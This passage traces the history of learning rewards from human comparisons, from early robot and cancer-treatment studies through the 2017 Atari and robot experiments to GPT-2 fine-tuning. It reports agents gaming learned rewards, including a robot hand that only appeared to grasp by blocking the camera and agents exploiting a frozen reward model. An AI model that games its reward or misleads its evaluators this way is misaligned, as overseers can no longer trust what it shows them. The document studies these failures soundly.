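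Akrour and colleagues also trained a real robot, the 58-centimetre humanoid Nao, to reach a pose such as a raised hand. The program first estimated the effects of the robot's three actions from 1,000 random movements. Averaged over five runs, the robot needed 10 rankings with 13 possible states and 24 with 20 states. The task was tiny, with shortest solutions of five and ten actions. They do not report who ranked the robot's attempts.

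On simulated tasks, the method needed fewer comparisons than Wilson and colleagues had reported. It learned to balance a pole on a moving cart after two comparisons, while theirs took about 15. This was partly because it described each run using nine features, one of which measured how close the pole stayed to its balanced position. The program had to learn little more than to give that feature a high weight.

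### Correcting or scoring the robot

Real users can also give a robot more than one bit of feedback at a time. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues trained the arm of a Baxter industrial robot to move groceries at a checkout. Ordinary planning software finds a path that avoids collisions, but people also have preferences that depend on the object. They want a knife kept away from bystanders, and a carton of eggs kept upright and close to the table.

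The robot proposes its best path, and the user improves on it. They can look through a ranked list and click on the first path that is better than the top one, or take hold of the arm and move part of the path. The improved path does not have to be ideal. The program then updates the weights of its scoring function:

new weights = old weights + features of the improved path − features of the proposed path

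Suppose one feature is the lowest height of the egg carton above the table. If the user lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 metres, the weight on that feature falls by 0.2, and paths that stay low now score better. Jain and colleagues proved that the average gap between the robot's paths and the best ones shrinks towards zero if corrections close, on average, a fixed fraction of the gap.

The tests covered 16 tasks and used 1,300 paths that an expert had rated. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, the method averaged 0.89 over the first 20 corrections. Hand-written rules scored 0.57, and a method that treated every correction as the perfect path scored 0.45. Five people from outside the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. Each task took them 5.5 minutes, with about three clicks and two hand corrections, and they rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average.

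Results from five users are much better evidence about people than results from a simulated expert, though five is a small group. The method also relied on a lot of prior knowledge. The program had information about which objects were sharp, fragile or heavy, and 75 of its features described the movement itself, including the arm's posture, the object's tilt and shaking, and the object's distance from nearby surfaces.

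Other researchers used numerical scores, as Knox and Stone had with TAMER. TAMER's trainer reacts while the agent is acting, and the program assigns each reaction to the last few actions, allowing for the delay in human responses. This makes credit assignment much easier than with a single verdict on a long run, but the trainer has to pay attention throughout. In 2014 Christian Daniel and colleagues instead used a numerical rating of each complete run. Wirth and colleagues note that any set of ratings can be turned into comparisons by ranking the higher-rated run above the lower.

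### Ranking actions without a reward function

In 2011 Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park took a different approach, in which the learner ranks actions without assigning rewards. Their main example was a simulation of cancer treatment that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had published in 2009, an earlier version of the problem used to test APRIL. To apply ordinary reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had to choose four thresholds and eight reward values, including −60 for a patient's death. There is no medical reason to prefer −60 to −30 or −600, but the choice of such numbers strongly affected the results.

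Cheng's group replaced the numbers with rules for comparing two courses of treatment. A course the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient dies in both, neither course is ranked above the other. If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it does at least as well on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size. So a course with toxicity 1.2 and tumour size 0.5 beats one with toxicity 1.4 and tumour size 0.6, but it can't be ranked against one with toxicity 0.8 and tumour size 0.9.

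A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is called a partial order. No reward function can represent it faithfully, because a reward function gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Scoring each course of treatment would require somebody to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, and the group wanted to avoid that judgment.

Chance complicates the comparison of policies, since the same policy may lead to many different courses. The group's definition makes policy A at least as good as policy B if, for every possible course, A is at least as likely to produce that course or a better one. Their algorithm does not calculate this directly. It improves a policy by comparing actions:

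1. It picks a state and two possible actions, such as a low and a high dose.
2. It simulates each action from that state and follows the current policy afterwards. It does this several times for each action.
3. It compares the resulting courses in pairs. If one action wins significantly more often, it records that this action is better in this state.
4. It trains a label ranker on all the records. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state, and the process starts again.

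A label ranker is a program that orders a fixed set of labels depending on the situation. Here the labels are the actions. The group trained one classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state, then ranked the actions by adding up the classifiers' votes. Four doses form six pairs, so they need six classifiers.

The simulations solve the credit assignment problem because both courses start from the same state and follow the same policy after the first action. A consistent difference between them must therefore be due to that action.

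The group's first case study used ordinary numerical rewards so that the ranking version could be compared with an older form of policy iteration. The older method learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others, and otherwise discarded everything it had found out about that state. With 17 possible actions, a clear winner is rare because neighbouring actions have almost the same effect. The ranking version could still learn that pushing hard to the left was worse than pushing gently to the right. On two tasks, balancing a pendulum and the mountain car, the older method succeeded less often as the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, while the ranking version's success rate stayed about the same.

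The other case study, again on cancer treatment, used the partial order. The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients who received one of four doses each month for six months. On 200 new patients, the group compared the learned policy with a random dose and with each of the four fixed doses. High fixed doses gave small tumours and high toxicity, while low ones gave large tumours and low toxicity. No random mixture of the fixed doses could beat the learned policy on both measures. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

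This is an advantage of comparisons over rewards, but it depends on a simulator that can restart from any state and a program that makes all the comparisons. The group simulated ten pairs of courses for each pair of doses, or 60 comparisons for a single state, a rate no doctor could keep up with. The comparisons also depend on the policy that the simulations follow, so a new policy needs new ones. A fitted reward function can score the new policy's runs without more comparisons.

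### What the field could do by 2017

Fürnkranz himself later worked on learning a reward. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) describes a learner that needs no model of how actions change the state, since such models are often hard to obtain. In each round, the policy produced ten runs and the learner received one new comparison. The learner fitted the reward to all the comparisons so far, then updated the policy, limiting how far it could move from the previous one. This limit kept the policy from settling too early on one way of acting, so its runs stayed varied enough to be worth comparing.

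They tested it on a grid world, the bicycle, the acrobot and a pendulum that the policy had to swing upright. The grid world had 25 features, one for each square. In the other tasks, the features measured how close the current state was to states the agent had already visited, so nobody had to design them by hand. The pendulum task used about 40 comparisons and 700 features, even though the pendulum's state is only an angle and a speed. Covering the states of a robot with many joints in the same way would take far more features.

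Wirth and colleagues also found that a simple fit that took less than a tenth of a second to compute often did as well as a statistical method that took at least a minute and a half. On the acrobot, their method reached a median score of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier preference-based method. But a program, rather than a person, answered all the questions, comparing runs by the task's hidden reward or the number of steps taken.

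Most of the methods in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues learned the reward as a weighted sum of features, which somebody had usually chosen in advance. This keeps the number of comparisons small, because the program has only a few weights to find. The expert no longer has to write a reward function but still has to choose the features, and no number of comparisons can make up for a missing one. Wirth and colleagues also knew of no algorithm that could deal with comparisons between runs that started in different states, where the expert might prefer a run because of how the robot acted or simply because it started in a better position.

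Most of the experiments used simulated experts because they needed so many answers. Averaging 15 rankings over 101 runs takes about 1,500 answers, which a program can supply in moments. But simulated experts don't get tired or change their minds as people do, and their preferences usually depend on quantities the learner can already measure. Apart from work with direct scoring, the clearest robotics examples with real people are Jain's study with five users and a 2017 driving study by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues.

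In the driving study, people compared short simulated trajectories of a car, and a program learned how much weight they gave to hand-coded features such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. The program chose each comparison to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as possible. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) report in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that the learned reward functions were similar for all the participants. People may agree about driving, or the features may have been too crude to show how their preferences differ.

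Katz and colleagues tested the second explanation with 15 licensed drivers and a similar simulator. They began with four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Then they added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each driver's answers. With the fifth feature, the reward function predicted new answers better for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 percent. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best.

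## What did the 2017 experiments show?

By 2017, machines had learned from comparisons on small problems, usually with hand-picked features and a program making the comparisons. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, of OpenAI and DeepMind, tried the same idea with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from millions of steps of experience. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Their reward model was a neural network that needed no hand-picked features, and on most tasks contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made the comparisons.

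### Three processes at once

The policy and the reward model were separate networks. Training the policy, asking people to compare clips and refitting the reward model all happened at the same time.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could pick a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which moves their predicted total rewards closer together.

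The two clips almost never started from the same state, which Wirth and colleagues had thought no existing algorithm could handle. The contractors were therefore told to judge only what happened in each clip and ignore how the agent got there, so having more lives left did not in itself make a player better.

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with policy gradient algorithms, which adjust it directly to make well-rewarded actions more probable and had worked with changing rewards before. On the robots, they added a small bonus for varied actions so that the policy would keep exploring after the reward changed.

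They also spread the comparisons throughout training. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons covered the random movements of an untrained policy, which gave the policy a sensible reward to start from. After that, comparisons became less and less frequent, falling to half the initial rate by the two-millionth time step.

### Random answers and disagreement

To allow for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however easy the question. When clip A's total reward is 1 higher than clip B's, the plain Bradley–Terry formula predicts a choice of A with probability 0.73. With random answers included, the prediction becomes

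0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

That is a small change, but the assumption matters more when the plain formula strongly favors one clip, because it keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. If a person picks a clip to which the plain formula gave a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 without the adjustment and 3.0 with it, so an accidental choice distorts the rewards less.

A neural network can also memorise a few hundred answers. To guard against this, the program trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and held back about 37 percent of the data from each as a test. It penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. The program then put the three models' outputs on the same scale and averaged them to get the policy's reward.

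Having three models also gave the program a simple way to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the models give clip A a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being chosen in one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the program would show the first, because either answer would contradict a confident prediction by one of the models. No answer to the second pair would do that, since all three models rate the two clips equally likely to be chosen.

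### Hiding the true reward

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent, along with other clues to the goal. Many simulators end a run when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal, so the researchers removed these endings. They put a black box over the score in the Atari games and covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also dropped the robots' penalties for using a lot of force, because people can't see force in a video.

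Contractors received a sentence or two about each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They answered the average question in three to five seconds. For comparison, one agent learned from a program that answered the same kind of question by always picking the clip with the higher true reward, and another trained directly on the true reward with standard reinforcement learning.

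Contractors received quite specific instructions for the robot tasks. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to settle near-ties. Such instructions are close to a reward function written in words. The tests therefore show that people can convey a given criterion by comparing clips, but provide less evidence about whether the method can discover what somebody wants when nobody has spelled it out.

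### Results on the simulated robots

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their progress was less steady. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. But on the Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers did clearly better. Contractors were told to prefer a robot standing upright, and this apparently guided the learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the original reward.

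More surprisingly, agents that received 1,400 answers from the program did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded the steps that usually lead to success and so guided the agent earlier. A conference reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis, because the program's answers came from the true reward and could hardly contain more information than it did. The published version mentions two more mundane possibilities, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions.

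A side project by Matthew Rahtz gives some informal support for the shaping explanation. He rebuilt the system and published the code as *learning from human preferences*. In the table-tennis game Pong, only points count, and a program had used the points to answer all the questions. His reward model still seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball. He saw this on a graph and did not test it further.

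The evidence for the human results is thin because each curve for human answers shows a single run, and reinforcement learning runs can differ a lot by chance. Each curve for the program's answers is an average over five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the human answers because time was short.

### Results on Atari

The Atari agents saw only the screen, and people answered 5,500 questions per game. Even with perfect answers from the program, the results varied:

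| Game | Program's answers, compared with training on the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Hard to learn in both cases |

On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of the program's answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons for the weaker results: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same agent by different standards, and answers came in at an uneven rate, so many could cover one narrow stage of training.

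In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short and confusing to judge. The program could compare clips without this difficulty because it used the true reward.

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the true reward. The game rewards the player for passing other cars, which an agent that drives at random hardly ever does, so training on the true reward made little progress. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. However, the comparison used only one learning algorithm, and a different one, DQN, had already reached comparable results using the true reward.

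### A backflip

The method is most useful when no reward function exists, so Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three new behaviours. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it.

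OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours hand-writing a reward function for the backflip. It rewarded backward rotation, and rewarded it more when the robot was high above the ground. This worked, but they thought the resulting backflip looked much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

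Nobody could score these behaviours, so the evidence is a set of videos. The researchers also made the comparisons themselves, knowing how the system would use them. Still, the backflip tests the original idea better than the benchmark tasks do, because the person had a picture of the behaviour in mind but no formula to copy.

The post also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators preferred these clips because they could not judge depth. Asking them more questions of the same kind would not have helped, since the reward model was predicting their answers correctly. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could see how far away things were.

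### Which parts mattered

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Christiano and colleagues ran their ablations with the program's answers, using 700 comparisons per run on the robots and 5,500 on Atari.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy later behaved in ways that the early clips had never shown. This is a very simple case of the over-optimisation problem, and it is the paper's main evidence that people need to keep comparing clips while the policy learns.

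The length of the clips also mattered a lot. On the robots, comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of answers. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

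The researchers also tested comparisons against scores by having the program report each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, the researchers essentially reduced each reward to its sign, which removed that difficulty, and neither comparisons nor scores worked better across all games.

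Choosing questions by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues called their measure a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the answer, the approach attempted in APRIL. In early tests, Rahtz also found that training was more likely to succeed with random questions, so he dropped the disagreement rule and used a single reward model. He was still able to train an agent to keep pace with other cars in Enduro, using his own answers.

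Later evidence is more favourable to the rule. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of choosing questions on a simulated four-legged robot, with a newer learning algorithm and up to 2,000 questions. Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagreed worked better than choosing at random, but choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible did not. How well the rule works seems to depend on the task and the rest of the system. Rahtz suggests that the failures may have occurred because the most uncertain pairs can be strange ones, from which the reward model learns little about ordinary behaviour.

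None of the ablations removed the assumption that 10 percent of answers are random. Rahtz left it out, and his agents still learned. But Lee and colleagues found that performance often suffered badly when a simulated teacher answered wrongly 10 percent of the time and the reward model didn't account for the errors. That error rate is twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed, since a random answer is right half the time.

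### What it cost

The agent trained for 50 million time steps on each Atari game. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips that people compared covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or about half a percent of the agent's experience.

Christiano and colleagues compared the cost of computing with the cost of human feedback. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine that cost about $700 a month, or roughly $25 for the run. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

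These figures cover one run of a system that already works. Rahtz reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that his project took eight months instead of the planned three, and that he spent about $850 on rented computing in addition to using his university's machines for free. Debugging took far longer than writing the code. One mistake in how the program scaled the rewards and images delayed him by a couple of months, partly because the reward model still predicted his answers perfectly well. Even on his simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in only one run out of three.

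### What was new

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed that of Wilson and colleagues. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and using it to learn much more complex behaviours.

The differences they listed are mostly about scale:

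| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Four degrees of freedom, or a small set of states | Dozens of degrees of freedom, or Atari screens |
| Reward | Weighted sum of hand-coded features | Neural network |
| What people compare | Whole trajectories | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds |

The last row shows why asking so many questions was practical. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but each took roughly a tenth of the time, so they estimated that total human time grew less than tenfold.

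Christiano and colleagues used short segments, as Wilson and colleagues had, but fitted a reward function instead of looking for a target policy. They also used real people and did not need to restart the simulator from chosen states. Running the three processes in parallel and averaging several reward models were new too, but they presented these as adjustments that deep networks had made necessary. They claimed the first evidence that learning from preferences could be scaled up economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems.

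Two of the three conference reviewers saw little novelty in the method. One called it a trivial extension of earlier work, and the other found it rather incremental and asked whether it did more than apply a neural network to harder tasks. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. The idea was old, as the first two said, but the results still deserved attention because it had been unclear whether a reward model with thousands of adjustable weights could learn anything useful from a few hundred human answers, or whether a policy would make it useless by exploiting its errors.

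### What scaling up gave up

The earlier researchers had tried hard to learn as much as possible from each question, an effort largely abandoned in the 2017 system. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), a talk by the lead researcher on APRIL, lists the "main concessions" that made the larger scale possible.

The biggest change is that the system no longer generates behaviour specifically to ask people about it. APRIL searched for a policy whose next run would be especially informative. The 2017 policy is trained only to earn as much reward as possible, and the program selects pairs of clips for people to compare from the resulting behaviour. If the policy does nearly the same thing every time, no rule for choosing pairs can find an informative one. But searching for an informative policy requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem before each question,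 which can take hours or days with deep networks.

Akrour also doubts that three networks can measure uncertainty well, and he thinks that choosing pairs by disagreement explores too much, much as Brochu and colleagues argued about images in 2007. He cites 2024 work by Hu and colleagues, who got better results than earlier methods using a single reward model and pairs chosen at random from only the most recent trajectories.

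By his account, deep methods need 500 or more comparisons, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that designed their questions. Question design explains only part of the gap. Some of the extra comparisons are needed because a network that starts from raw observations or screen images has to learn its own features, whereas the older methods started with well-chosen ones.

Whether 500 comparisons are too many depends on who has to make them. At three to five seconds each, they take a contractor well under an hour. Akrour's current project advises farmers when to plant, water and fertilise. Each user may want a different balance between yield and other goals, and he thinks 500 comparisons are probably too many to ask for. He also notes that several people shared the work of training each agent in the 2017 study, which defeats the purpose if the agent is supposed to learn one person's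 preferences. The old question of how to choose comparisons carefully under a limited budget has therefore come back. *UBP2* (2026) treats it as the central problem, while fitting rewards with the same Bradley–Terry formula as the 2017 system.

### Judging clips, rewarding steps

The 2017 design also left the credit assignment problem unsolved. The human comparisons constrain only the sum of the rewards in each clip, but the reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward of every step. Suppose the best-fitting total for a three-step clip is 3. Step rewards of 1, 1 and 1 fit the comparisons as well as 3, 0 and 0, or −2, 0 and 5. Under the last set, the policy learns to avoid the first action, although that action may have made the clip good.

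Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured how much this mismatch reduces performance. Their method also learns a score for each step from comparisons of whole segments, but the score estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, whereas the 2017 model estimated a reward. The method uses these scores only as a total for each segment, which it converts into a weight, exp(total / λ). A smaller λ favours the segments with the highest totals more strongly. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a segment given that segment's weight. With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 has about 7.4 times as much influence as one with a total of 0.

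They compared this with an otherwise similar method that weighted each action by its own score. The tests covered ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button, with segments of 64 steps and a program as the judge. These are the average success rates, for two kinds of network:

| Comparisons | Weights from whole segments | Weights from single steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
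| 50 | 51% and 52% | 40% and 44% |
| 500 | 78% and 78% | 67% and 63% |

The single-step method got much worse as the segments grew from one step to about 16, while the segment method stayed fairly stable. With one-step segments, the two methods are identical and the mismatch disappears, but the 2017 ablations had already shown that the reward model learns very little from people's answers about single frames. People can judge longer clips more easily, but it is harder to work out the rewards for individual steps from their answers.

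Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people to make 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. In the door-opening task, their method succeeded up to 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best alternative. In the button-pressing task, the figures were 57 and 55 percent, too close to show which method was better.

The test conditions suited the method. The recorded behaviour came from four policies of different skill, so most segments were good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that giving every action in a segment the same weight is a disadvantage when the segment mixes good and bad actions. They also worked from a fixed set of recordings, whereas the 2017 agents kept producing new clips for people to judge. Those judgements could correct some of the reward model's mistakes, so the mismatch may have done less harm in the 2017 experiments.

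People also may not judge a clip by adding up its rewards. The reviewer who recommended the 2017 paper suspected that they respond to something closer to value, meaning how well things are likely to go from here. Suppose the Hopper covers the same distance in two clips, but one ends with the robot toppling over. The summed rewards could be equal, yet most people would prefer the clip in which the robot is still steady. The contractors' instructions to consider only what they saw in the clip discouraged such judgments but could hardly prevent them.

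According to *SP3O* (2026), research by Knox and colleagues in 2022 supported this suspicion. The paper finds the summed-reward assumption in most of the literature since 2017, including the work on language models. Its own model of human judgment adds an estimate of how well the policy shown in the clip would do from the clip's end onward. Even a better formula like this gives each clip a single score, and some preferences can't be represented that way. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a person who compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Without making a mistake, this person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

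## How did the method move from games to language between 2017 and 2020?

The 2017 agents had to find good behaviour by chance before anyone could prefer it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring. An agent that acts at random never gets that far, so people see only pairs of equally bad clips. A person comparing clips can also convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to solve both problems by also showing the agent how an expert plays.

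### Adding demonstrations

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine rounds of each of nine games. Training then went as follows:

1. The agent learned to imitate the expert.
2. An annotator compared short clips of the agent's play, and a program fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in 2017.
3. The agent played for 50 million steps, using the reward model's scores as its reward. The annotator kept comparing new clips, up to a total of 6,800 pairs.

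In one version, a program also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's play and marked the expert's as better, which produced extra comparisons without more human work. In most runs, a program also labeled the other comparisons, using the true score.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress at all in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. These are average scores for six of the games, where both kinds of agent had the demonstrations:

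| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

The agents with a learned reward beat the expert at Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have achieved. They did very badly at Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface from time to time, partly because comparisons do not record how much better the winning clip was. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the reward model underestimated the large bonus for bringing divers to the surface.

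Ibarz and colleagues also ran the method with contractors as annotators, once per game and schedule. Human answers worked better than the program's only in BeamRider, and they worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors seem to have tried to encourage progress. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

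### Freezing the reward model

The 2017 experiments had shown that comparisons collected only at the start of training produce poor agents. In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. That reward model had already learned from thousands of comparisons of increasingly skilled play.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as good. The original agents had probably found some of the same loopholes, but an annotator soon saw the resulting clips and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent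 reward hacking only after the comparisons had stopped.

### Ratings of translations and summaries

Language researchers were meanwhile trying to train text systems on human judgments, partly because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber described translation as a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a phrase Christiano and colleagues had not used for their own work that summer.

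Nguyen and colleagues' system translated a sentence, received one rating and adjusted its policy directly, without a reward model. A program simulated the ratings. It computed BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation, and then distorted the score to resemble human ratings. On new text, undistorted ratings raised BLEU by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese. Training on human translations of the same sentences raised it by 1.5 and 1.2, so these ratings were about as useful as full translations. When the researchers added as much random variation as they had measured in real raters, the gain on the sentences used for training fell by about 30 percent. The system still improved when every rating was either 0 or 1.

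Real ratings were harder to use. An e-commerce site had collected 148,000 star ratings from its users for translated product titles, and training on them failed. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) suspected that the users' ratings were too unreliable, so they had university students judge 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students gave marks out of five, and fourteen chose between pairs.

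The students agreed with each other at 0.23 for marks and 0.24 for choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for each student's habit of marking high or low raised agreement on marks to 0.28. A reward model fitted to the corrected marks was also more accurate than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices. Using it to train a translation system improved the system's score by more than one BLEU point. These results are evidence against the idea that comparisons are always more reliable than marks. Students found it hard to choose between two translations that were bad in similar ways, and no correction for personal habits exists for choices.

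In summarisation, the usual reward was ROUGE, which counts how many short word sequences from a human-written reference summary appear in the machine's summary. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE scores with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 news summaries. The correlation for individual summaries was below 0.3, and people rated only about 40 percent of the summaries with good ROUGE scores as good. Böhm and colleagues then fitted a reward model to the same ratings and got the best results by turning the ratings into pairs and using the Bradley–Terry formula, the opposite of what Kreutzer and colleagues had found for translation. People rated summaries from systems trained on this reward higher than those from the best existing systems.

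These projects showed that a few hundred or a few thousand human judgments could improve a text system. Kreutzer's and Böhm's groups each fitted a reward model once, to a fixed set of judgments, and did not update it with judgments of their trained systems' output. OpenAI's researchers collected many more judgments, including new ones as the policy changed, and used much larger language models for both the policy and the reward.

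### From Atari to GPT-2

Christiano had wanted to use language models from early on. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype using LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It did not look promising enough to scale up, by his account. Language models then improved quickly with the transformer, a network design that can relate any word in a passage directly to any other. By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a transformer that could continue almost any text fluently.

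In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit.

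Labellers, people paid to make the comparisons, saw four texts at a time and picked the best, because reading the original passage took much of their time and they only had to do it once. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four options:

P(A is picked) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D))

If A has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the model predicts that people will pick A 48 percent of the time.

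The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a score instead of a next word. It therefore started with what GPT-2 had learned about language, while the Atari reward models learned to interpret the screen from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

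In an early version of the experiment, labellers gave marks from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted as the model improved. Kreutzer's students didn't have to adjust to an improving model because they had judged a fixed set of translations.

The method worked well on the book tasks with only 5,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive tone and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on scores from an existing program that classified product reviews as positive or negative, instead of on human comparisons. Labellers preferred the model trained on human comparisons to this one 77 percent of the time.

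### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score soon stops producing coherent English. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model this way with the review classifier as the reward, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for such text were meaningless.

They prevented this by charging the policy for moving away from the model it started from. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to a text y after the prompt x, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the original model gives to it. The policy is trained to maximise

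R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

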